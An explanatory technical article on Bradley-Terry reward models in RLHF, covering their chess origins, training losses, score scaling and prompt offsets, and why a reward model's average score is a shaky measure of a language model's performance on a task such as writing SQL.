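# Bradley-Terry reward models in RLHF and what their average reward says about performance on a task

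## What a Bradley-Terry reward model is and what its average is meant to measure

A reward model takes a prompt x and a language model's response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). To train it, developers have people choose between two responses to the same prompt, then adjust the model to score the preferred response higher. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

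After training, a reward model can score any text with little computation and no further human labour. It can therefore be used to evaluate a language model on a task. The language model responds to the task's prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the average score is taken as a measure of the language model's performance. How well the average measures performance depends on what the scores mean, which comes from the human choices used in training and the Bradley-Terry rule.

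### Human choices and the RLHF pipeline

Bradley-Terry reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good examples of questions and answers. They then collect human choices between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to write high-scoring responses more often. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to where it started, because the reward model only approximates human preferences and the language model can learn to exploit its mistakes.

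In 2017 researchers used RLHF to train software to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of its play. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI later named RLHF as the training method behind ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, where it is used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. Other post-training methods reward a language model for answers that can be checked automatically.

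A single human choice carries little information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. A person asked who the South African president is. One language model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's response. The reward model learns from the prompt, the two responses and which one the person preferred. It isn't given a grade for either response or the reason for the choice, which could have been the more current name, the extra care or just the greater length.

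### One score per player

The rule that connects such choices to scores comes from chess. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He gave each player i a positive strength p_i and assumed that

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A player of strength 3 thus beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Zermelo tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same rule in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare objects two at a time. Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928* that they may not have known of Zermelo's paper, since they did not cite it.

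Most work today uses the logarithm of the strength, r_i = ln p_i, which can be any number, positive or negative. Put e^(r_i) in place of p_i, divide top and bottom by e^(r_i), and the rule becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, so a difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7, which changes the probability a lot between closely matched players but very little once one of them is a heavy favourite. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, a short note from 2000, includes a passage in which Bradley and Terry told readers to base any talk of differences on the logarithms.

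The Bradley-Terry model describes each player with one number, a score. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the assumptions that lead to the model, the simplest of which is that odds multiply along a chain. If i is a 3-to-1 favourite over j, and j is a 2-to-1 favourite over k, then i must be a 6-to-1 favourite over k. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds between any two players are the difference between their scores. The choice of curve matters less. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

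The assumption about odds excludes some patterns of preference. Ten players form 45 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, but the rule has only nine free numbers to fit them with, because adding a constant to all ten scores changes nothing. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of scores can reproduce a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If people prefer a short response to a medium one, the medium one to a long one, and the long one to the short one, any Bradley-Terry model will get at least one of those preferences wrong.

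### Scores that depend on covariates

Zermelo's version has another limitation, which matters more for language models: a player who has never played has no score. Sports analysts run into this with new teams. Their remedy, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, describe it, is to predict the score from covariates, meaning observed features such as a team's composition or its funding. The statistician A. Springall worked out a version of this in 1973. In the form that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley-Terry model* gives, the log-strength is a weighted sum of the covariates:

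r_i = β_1 x_i1 + β_2 x_i2 + … + β_s x_is.

The data now determine the weights β, which all the players share, and a new team gets a score before its first match.

Fang and colleagues give a more general rule that contains both versions:

P(i beats j) = σ(u_i − u_j + (x_i − x_j)·v).

Here u_i is a merit that belongs to player i alone, x_i is the list of the player's covariates, and v holds the shared weights. With v at zero this is Zermelo's rule, and with every u_i at zero it is Springall's. To get from there to a reward model, keep the u_i at zero and replace the weighted sum with a function r that need not be linear. The "player" is now a prompt together with a response, and the covariates are the text of both:

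P(people prefer y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

In practice r is a large neural network. Developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. The rest of the network condenses the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 for the language model LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues). These numbers serve as the covariates in Springall's formula, and the last layer computes the score as their weighted sum. Unlike in Springall's 1973 version, training shapes the covariates as well as the weights, adjusting the whole network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

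*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong a preference is, explains in its appendix that RLHF can hardly do without covariates because the items are typically unique pairs of a prompt and a response. Each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with only about N/2 comparisons. If each response had its own free score, that score would be tied only to its single opponent's, and the best fit would send every winner's score to plus infinity and every loser's to minus infinity. A shared function prevents this because learning from one comparison changes its scores for all similar texts, but it also means that every score on a new text is an extrapolation.

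### Leaderboards and reward models

AI developers use both versions of the rule, and it is easy to confuse the two because both produce a "Bradley-Terry score".

On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see responses from two anonymous language models and vote for one. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) treats the language models as players and each vote as a match. This is Zermelo's version, with one score per language model and no covariates. Sun and colleagues cite 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which is over 26,000 matches per language model on average. A reward model instead gives a score to each pair of prompt and response. Its training data usually contain only one comparison for each response, and it can score responses that nobody has voted on.

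A leaderboard score is at least about the right thing, a language model. But it describes performance on whatever mixture of prompts the visitors happen to type. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, use the example of SQL, the language in which programmers write queries to databases. SQL queries made up 0.6% of the prompts on Chatbot Arena, so they had almost no influence on the ranking. A separate SQL leaderboard would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, and collecting those would take around a million votes in total and months of waiting. (Their own solution was to train a leaderboard that varies with the prompt.)

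Anyone with a few hundred SQL prompts can have a language model respond to them and score the responses with a reward model the same day, without waiting for votes. But the reward model scores individual responses, and the aim is to evaluate the language model that wrote them.

### From scores for text to a score for a language model

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) write in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that "the reward is a property of text, not of a generative model". The same response to the same prompt gets the same score whichever language model wrote it. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, it will usually write different responses with different scores if given the same prompt twice. The distribution of responses it might give to a prompt x, written π(·|x) for a language model π, is a property of the model. Hasanaliyev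 and colleagues score a language model on a single prompt by the mean of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π(·|x), which they estimate from 32 responses.

A task has many prompts, so it takes a second average to score a language model on the task. Frick and colleagues describe a task as a probability distribution Q over prompts. For a company that has kept a record of its employees' requests, Q could give equal weight to each request on file. The average reward of language model π on the task is then

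V(π) = E_{x∼Q} E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ],

where E stands for the mean. In words: draw a prompt from Q, let the language model respond, score the response, and repeat until the mean settles down. V(π) depends on the task and the reward model as well as on π, so a change to either can change the number while the language model stays exactly the same.

RLHF uses the same expression in its reinforcement learning step. Liu and colleagues write the goal of that step as maximizing the mean of r(x, y) over prompts from a training distribution and responses from the language model, then add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. People who train language models therefore watch this number rise all the time, which may be part of why it is natural to read it as performance. But a quantity can be useful for training without being a good scale for measuring performance.

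### An example with two language models and four SQL prompts

Suppose a company wants a language model to write SQL queries for its staff and has two candidates, A and B. The task consists of four equally weighted prompts. Each candidate writes one response to each prompt, and a reward model scores all eight responses. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Score of A's response | Score of B's response |
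|---|---|---|
| 1. List customers who placed no order last year | 5 | 1 |
| 2. Total the sales for each month | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Find duplicate email addresses | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Show the three best-selling products per region | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2.00 | 1.75 |

On average reward A comes out ahead, by 0.25. Before the company picks A, it needs answers to three questions.

- What does the 2.00 mean? The Bradley-Terry rule gives meaning only to differences between scores. Add 10 to every number in the table and all the predicted choices stay the same, while the averages become 12.00 and 11.75. Zermelo dealt with this by fiat and made his chess players' strengths add up to 100. Reward models have even more slack, because each prompt can have its own prompt offset, a number c(x) added to the scores of all responses to that prompt, and as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, note, this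 alters no comparison within the prompt.

- What does the gap of 0.25 mean? B has the higher score on three of the four prompts, and A's lead comes entirely from the 5 on prompt 1. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to improve a language model's responses only has to put responses in the right order. An average asks for more than that. Change the 5 to 3.5 and the order of the eight scores is the same as before, but A's average falls to 1.625 and B is ahead.

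- Would people agree? Nobody at the company has read the eight queries. The scores are predictions from choices that other people made about other prompts, few of which may have involved a database, and a programmer who ran A's first query might find that it returns the wrong customers.

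## Training the reward model on pairs of responses

The meaning of the 2.00 and the 1.75 in the SQL example depends on how the reward model was trained. Developers draw prompts, get two responses to each, and have someone choose between them. They then give a language model a single numerical output and adjust the model until its scores fit the choices. Several decisions in this process change the size of the scores, and therefore their average, but hardly affect their order.

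### Collecting the choices

The two responses often come from the language model that developers want to improve, which answers each prompt twice. Other datasets, such as PRISM, mix responses from several language models. A reward model trained on only one language model's responses has to extrapolate further when it scores another's during evaluation.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one such collection. Annotators rated two responses to a prompt on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people usually judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar answers. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three answers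 were far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs, of which 6,766 went into training.

The annotators' instructions were to prioritize following the prompt, then correctness, then formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if all else was equal. A reward model trained on their choices predicts what people with those instructions would choose. A company that only cares whether a query returns the right rows would have written different instructions.

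Some developers have a language model choose the better response in each pair. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included choices by GPT-4. On test pairs that people had judged, the two models scored within 2.2 percentage points of each other. On pairs that GPT-4 had judged, the Skywork model scored 10.8 to 19.2 points higher. Wang and colleagues suspect that the GPT-4 training data explain this lead. If so, an average reward from the Skywork model partly measures how well responses match the kind GPT-4 would choose.

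### The output layer and the loss

The layer that outputs the score usually takes the network's internal state at the last token (a word or part of one) as its input, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*. A language model reads from left to right, so only that state can reflect the whole prompt and response. The network scores the two responses separately, and the scores are compared only in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, so a reward model trained on pairs can later score a single response.

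For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The σ term is the probability the reward model assigns to the person's choice, so minimising the average loss over all comparisons makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)). The size of this gradient is the probability the model assigns to the opposite choice.

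| Gap Δ (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training on a pair changes the reward model a lot if the model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one, and very little if it already scores the preferred one far higher.

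Suppose people make ten otherwise identical comparisons between two types of response, say queries with and without a short explanation, and the explained query wins seven. Each win raises the reward gap Δ by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(Δ), and each loss lowers it by an amount proportional to σ(Δ). These changes cancel when σ(Δ) = 0.7, because 7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7, so the fitted gap is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. More generally, training adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match the observed win rates, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains in its treatment of RLHF.

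So the reward gap reflects how often people choose one response over another, not how much better it is. If every annotator prefers the query with tidier indentation, the gap will be large even though nobody cares very much. The gap may be small when a query silently drops half the customers, if only half the annotators notice.

### When one type always wins

If the explained query wins all ten comparisons, the loss always falls as the reward gap grows. The loss per comparison is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. The best-fitting gap is therefore infinite, which statisticians call separation.

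Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how badly a single comparison can distort the fitted scores. They take three items with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. If the first item wins that one comparison (probability 0.73), its fitted lead over the third is plus infinity. If it loses (probability 0.27), the fitted lead is minus infinity, and the third item looks like the best of the three.

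Scores grow without limit less easily when one function produces them all. But once a reward model puts every training pair in the right order, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair. The order stays the same, but every gap doubles, so A's lead in the SQL example grows from 0.25 to 0.50. Getting every training pair right isn't hard when there are more features than comparisons, because a weighted sum of the features can then nearly always order the whole training set correctly. Liu and colleagues list 8,192 features for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, and Wang and colleagues trained a language model of that size on 6,766 comparisons.

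The usual remedy is to stop training early. The gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so growth slows sharply. With small, equal steps, a free gap takes about 145 times as long to reach 10 as to reach 5. Lambert reports that most developers go through the data only once. Wang and colleagues found that a second pass made the loss on held-out pairs much higher. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that the developers of the dialogue agent Sparrow also used a single pass, with no other regularisation.

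Another remedy is to add a penalty for large scores, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does when it ranks a software agent's attempts at a task. If one type of response always wins, adding 0.05Δ² to the loss stops the score gap Δ at 1.6, which gives a predicted win probability of 84%. Adding 0.005Δ² instead stops the gap at 3.4 and gives a probability of 97% from the same choices.

Zhu and colleagues soften the labels instead. After each training pass, they move the recorded outcomes, which start as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, towards the reward model's predicted probabilities. A pair compared only once loses its influence before it can make a score grow without bound, while pairs compared many times keep roughly their observed win rates. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a term to the training objective to guarantee a finite optimum.

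All of these keep the scores finite, but where people nearly always agree, the gap between two responses' scores depends on the length of training or the strength of a penalty as well as on the data. Two reward models trained on the same choices can rank every response identically and still have average rewards on different scales.

### Learning from one comparison per response

With about one comparison per response, a reward model relies on the function that all responses share. Liu and colleagues show how that function carries information from one response to another. If r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of features and η the list of weights, the gap between two responses is

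η·[φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)],

and training is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. If someone prefers a query that leaves out cancelled orders, the weights on whatever features set it apart go up, and so do the scores of other queries with those features.

The same sharing also spreads mistakes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, the reward model may give credit for detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) adds that these surface cues do predict the chosen response in the training data, so a reward model that uses them is fitting its data correctly. The problem arises when the task is different. A friendly introduction may have helped with travel advice, but it doesn't fix a query that returns the wrong customers.

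Some pairs also change the weights more than others. The update to η is the gradient size multiplied by the difference between the two responses' feature lists, so two responses with similar features barely change the weights, even if the reward model has them in the wrong order. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) calls this a representation distance bias and proposes a normalised loss to counter it. The bias could be serious for SQL, because a correct query and a wrong one may differ by a single word.

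### Does the fitted function approach the true one?

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give the first convergence proof for Bradley-Terry reward models built on neural networks. They assume that each response has a fixed true utility, and that an annotator sees this utility plus a personal bias. If the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses has a logistic distribution, the annotator's choices fit the Bradley-Terry rule exactly. They prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the differences between fitted scores approach the differences between true utilities. The scores themselves can still be off by a constant, which can vary from prompt to prompt if annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

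The proof requires the features to be fixed in advance, but developers normally train them along with the rest of the model. It also requires the true utility to change smoothly with the features, near-unanimous preferences to be rare, and training to get close to the best possible fit.

Even then, the guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of features and comparisons. Its main factor shrinks with the number of comparisons n as n^(−b/(b+d)), where d is the number of features and b depends mostly on how smooth the true utility is. With b = 2 and 4,096 features, a million comparisons reduce this factor only from 1 to 0.993. Reward models may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees, because real text probably varies along far fewer than 4,096 independent directions.

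The proof also implies that reward gaps are estimated most accurately when the two responses are closely matched. Estimating a win probability of 51% when the truth is 50% makes the gap wrong by 0.04, but estimating 99% when the truth is 98% makes it wrong by 0.70. Large gaps are therefore the least reliable, and a few of them can dominate an average, as the gap of 5 on the first SQL prompt did.

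### Order consistency and the classifier alternative

Sun and colleagues call ranking responses in the right order "order consistency", and any increasing transformation of the true utility achieves it. They prove that a reward model that agrees with the annotators often enough must also mostly agree with the true order, provided annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is larger. The bound is loose, though, since 99% agreement with the annotators guarantees at best 60% agreement with the true order.

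The Bradley-Terry loss is optional if only the order of the responses matters. One alternative splits each pair into two separate examples, labeled "won" and "lost", and trains any off-the-shelf classifier to predict the label from the response's features. The classifier's log-odds are used as the score. This score estimates a response's chance of winning against a typical opponent in the training data, so it would change if the opponents were stronger.

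The researchers compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models of up to 8 billion parameters and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used existing "golden" reward models in place of human annotators, which let them set the share of wrong labels anywhere from 5% to 38%. They used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, then used the golden reward model to measure how much better the pick was than the language model's usual response.

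The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry reward models, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. At a moderate noise level, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

The researchers also tried comparisons across prompts, where the annotator chooses between responses to two different prompts. This is compatible with the theory, and it produced better reward models. Two responses by the same language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators mislabel many such pairs. In a worked example from the paper, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, and 84.3% if the variance in quality is ten times as large. Pairing responses from different prompts increases this variance, and it helped most where responses to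 the same prompt were similar.

These experiments are good evidence about picking responses, but they provide almost no evidence about the average reward. Best-of-500 selection compares responses to one prompt and uses only the order of their scores. The cross-prompt result is further weakened because the golden reward model labeled those pairs by comparing its own scores on different prompts. If it had learned only from choices within prompts, its arbitrary prompt offsets affected the labels too. A human annotator would have to decide whether a decent SQL query is better than a mediocre travel plan, and it isn't clear what the answer would mean.

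### Ties and strength of preference

Suppose annotators compare two types of response, A and B, 100 times, and A wins 40, B wins 20 and 40 are ties. Dropping the ties gives a fitted reward gap of log(40/20) = 0.69. Counting a tie as half a win for each type gives log(60/40) = 0.41. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs whose ratings averaged to zero, which removed noise but also removed many of the pairs that would have kept gaps small.

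Some models give ties their own probability, such as the Bradley-Terry-Davidson model that *EigenBench* (2025) uses to compare language models' values. A similar problem arises when both responses are bad. Wang and colleagues left out judgements that neither response was valid. Sparrow's developers kept such cases and added a phantom option with a score of 0 to the comparison, which gives the scores a fixed reference point.

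Annotators can also record how strongly they prefer a response. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of using this strength m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

- The margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), asks for a gap of more than m before it treats a pair as settled. It inflates gaps. If a type wins seven of ten comparisons, all with m = 1, the fitted gap is 1.43 instead of 0.85, and anyone who puts that into the Bradley-Terry rule will read a 70% win rate as 81%.
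- The scaled loss, −m log σ(Δ), counts a pair m times. Seven slight wins then weigh less than three strong losses (7 against 9), so the type that people chose seven times out of ten ends up with the lower score.

The scaled loss may be closer to what a company wants, since a disastrous response to one query can outweigh small improvements on several others. But its scores no longer translate directly into win rates.

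### Ratings instead of choices

Annotators can rate each response instead of comparing responses, and the reward model then learns to predict the rating. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and choices for the same responses, so they could compare the two methods fairly. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. In their October 2024 results, every reward model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

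| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices with scaled loss | 93.7 |

Extrapolating the weights of the last version raised the reward model's score to 94.1, at the time the highest of more than 140 reward models. Helpfulness ratings and pairwise preferences seem to complement each other. When both responses in a pair had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

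The best rating-based and choice-based versions rank responses about equally well, but their scores have very different ranges. The rating-based model's scores mostly fall between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful, so an average of 3.2 means slightly better than mostly helpful. The final Bradley-Terry version gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.50 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. This is a good reason to consider ratings for anyone who wants an average, although it relies on annotators using the scale the same way for every kind of prompt.

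*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to learn an interpretable rating scale mostly from people's choices between responses. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that people prefer one response to another is then the probability that a rating drawn for the first is higher than a rating drawn for the second. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which quality is continuous and follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. The general model can also represent a response that people either love or hate. For example, a response equally likely to be rated 2 or 9 has a mean rating of 5.5, but it beats a response that is always rated 5 half the time.

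Choices between responses alone still don't establish whether a score of 5 is good. The paper therefore adds labels of good, normal or bad to some of the training data, which requires someone to decide what counts as good. Training then pushes each labeled response's probabilities into the matching part of the scale. Across four sizes of reward model, this changed the overall benchmark score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, so the scale became easier to interpret with almost no loss of accuracy.

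## Why scores on different prompts may not share a zero

Training a reward model for longer can change the distance between its scores. Training constrains the scores' zero point even less, because the model can add a different constant to all the scores for each prompt.

### The proof and what it means for the average

Take any reward model r and any prompt offset c(x), and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

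r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) + c(x) − r(x, y⁻) − c(x) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻).

The training loss depends on the scores only through this difference, and pairwise accuracy depends only on its sign, so r and r′ have the same loss and the same accuracy.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the offset cancels in every one of them. Liu and colleagues note that developers therefore either impose a normalization constraint or interpret the reward model only through the comparisons it implies. The average reward is not a comparison. Putting r′ into its definition gives

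V′(π) = V(π) + E_{x∼Q}[c(x)].

The extra term is the mean offset over the task's prompts, which is the same for every language model. It therefore cancels when A and B respond to the same prompts, and V′(A) − V′(B) = V(A) − V(B). Two tasks have different prompts and therefore different mean offsets, so the data do not determine V(π) itself or the difference between a language model's averages on two tasks.

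If we subtract 3 from every score on the first two prompts in the SQL example, the new scores fit the annotators' choices exactly as well as the old ones.

| Prompts | A, original | B, original | A, shifted | B, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| All four | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On average, A still leads B by 0.25 over all four prompts and by 1.50 on the first two, and still trails by 1.00 on the last two. But A seems better on the first two prompts than on the last two under the original scores, and worse under the shifted scores. The choices are no evidence for one set of scores over the other.

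The cancellation only works if both language models respond to the same prompts. Suppose B's response to prompt 1 is lost to a time-out, and the company averages B's other three scores. A and B then tie at 2.00 on the original scores, but B leads by 1.00 to 0.50 on the shifted scores.

Offsets also matter when scores are used to filter a dataset with many prompts. An offset moves all the responses to a prompt up or down together, so it can change which responses score above a threshold or fall in the dataset's top 30%. It doesn't affect which of several responses to the same prompt scores highest.

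### Offsets in real reward models

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured an offset by keeping the response fixed and changing one detail of the prompt. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. Here they used the 1,737 pairs in which the detail should make no difference to the response, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers excluded any response whose wording would have to change with the person's race or sex, then scored the rest under both versions of the prompt with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model.

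The same text scored 0.243 higher on average under the "white" prompt than under the "black" one, and 0.236 higher under the "male" prompt than under the "female" one. The score was higher under the "white" prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 74%. If two responses to the same prompt differed by 0.24, the predicted chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred would be 56%.

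Most of this difference is a prompt offset. Scoring responses under the white prompt instead of the black one raised their reward by 0.331 if they were written for the white prompt and by 0.153 if they were written for the black one. The average of the two, about 0.24, is a constant offset that applies whichever prompt the response was written for. Bradley-Terry training can't correct it, because annotators never compare responses across the two prompts.

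Responses get a bonus when they are scored under the prompt they were written for. This bonus is half the difference between the two figures, or about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. It depends on the response, so it doesn't cancel when two language models are compared on the same prompts. A language model that tailors its responses to a person's race or sex could therefore gain an advantage over one that ignores these details.

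Suppose someone checks whether a language model serves men and women equally well by averaging this reward model's scores separately for each group's prompts. They would find a gap even if the responses were identical. Demir and colleagues avoid this problem in their training method by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in the responses, then scoring both groups' responses under the same prompt. This is possible because the two groups' prompts are nearly identical. Word swaps would not work for tasks as different as writing a SQL query and planning a trip.

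The zero can also differ between ordinary groups of prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset at their median length. All 17 scorers they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, and the drop was clearly more than noise for 15 of them. Human helpfulness ratings for the two halves differed by 0.05, which is within the noise. Someone who looked only at the average reward might conclude that the language models struggled with long prompts, which the human ratings don't support.

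They also tested thresholds by choosing a cut-off that kept 30% of the responses to half of the prompts in HelpSteer, an earlier dataset. For five of the six main reward models, the same cut-off kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, since the two datasets drew on different language models. The scores alone don't show how much of it comes from better responses and how much from a higher offset.

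### Ways of fixing the zero

The simplest method is to subtract one constant from all scores. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) shifted its reward model's scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. InstructGPT's developers did the same in 2022 with responses written by their labelers. An average score of 0.5 is then half a point above the average for the human-written texts.

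Subtracting one constant can't remove a separate offset for every prompt, though. This doesn't matter if the references respond to the task's own prompts, because subtracting their average reward then compares two sets of responses to the same prompts. If the references respond to other prompts, the method assumes that the mean offset is the same on those prompts as on the task's.

Another method adds a penalty during training. Eisenstein and colleagues proposed one in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), where they wanted to combine the scores of several reward models. As Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, different reward models tend to settle on different offsets for the same prompt, which makes statistics computed over their scores meaningless. The penalty is a small multiple of

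(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

The centering penalty is zero when one score is as far above 0 as the other is below it. The penalty depends only on the midpoint of the two scores, not the gap between them, so a flexible enough reward model can bring it to zero without changing any predicted choice.

The penalty pulls the average of the two rewards in each training pair toward 0, regardless of how good the responses are. It does this even when both responses to an easy prompt are correct and both responses to a hard prompt are wrong. An average reward of 0.5 on hard prompts could therefore correspond to worse responses than an average of 0.2 on easy ones.

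#### A learned offset

Wang, Shi and colleagues were worried about an offset tied to the format of a response. Suppose the training data contain only academic papers for prompts that ask for papers, and only short briefs for prompts that ask for briefs. No comparison pairs a paper with a brief, so the data don't determine the level of one group's rewards relative to the other's. A reward model takes the prompt and response as one text, so it may add the offset to any text that looks like an academic paper. The offset cancels when two papers are compared, but not when a language model responds to a request for a brief with a paper and that response is compared with a brief. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technology article (−3.01) above an advertisement (−3.15).

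Their remedy adds a second output layer, which reads the network's state at the end of the prompt and predicts an offset C(x). An extra term in the loss,

(r(x, y⁺) − C(x))² + (r(x, y⁻) − C(x))²,

trains C(x) to match the mean score of the responses to each prompt. The developers then subtract C(x) from the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning. In the example, a reward model trained this way put the advertisement first, at −4.19 against −5.76.

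That change in order must come from training, either from the extra term or from chance differences between two training runs, because subtracting the same C(x) from both texts' scores cannot reorder them. If m is the midpoint of a pair's scores and Δ is the gap between them, the extra term equals 2(m − C(x))² + Δ²/2. The second part penalises large gaps, much like the penalties that keep scores finite when one type of response always wins. As a way of fixing the zero, the method has the same weakness as the centring penalty, because the typical training response to each prompt counts as 0 whether it is good or bad.

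#### Subtracting the scores of sampled references

Developers can also have other language models respond to each of the task's prompts, then subtract the average score of these reference responses from every score on that prompt. This removes any prompt offset. The average reward becomes V(π) − V(π_ref), which human choices do determine. Here π_ref stands for the language models that wrote the reference responses.

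The method also measures A's lead over the references rather than how well A does on the task. Suppose the references average 2.0 on the first two SQL prompts and 0.0 on the last two. A's lead over them is 0.5 on the first pair and 1.5 on the second, and the shift of 3 points doesn't change either lead. A may look stronger on the second pair only because the reference language models are bad at finding duplicate email addresses. The method assumes that the references do equally well on every prompt, unless only the lead over them matters.

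#### Ratings and satisfaction

Training a reward model on ratings instead of comparisons removes the arbitrary offset for each prompt. If h is the rating and the loss is (r(x, y) − h)², adding c(x) to the scores for prompt x lowers the loss only if it brings their mean closer to the prompt's mean rating. The raters therefore set the zero, and prompts share one only if the raters hold them all to the same standard.

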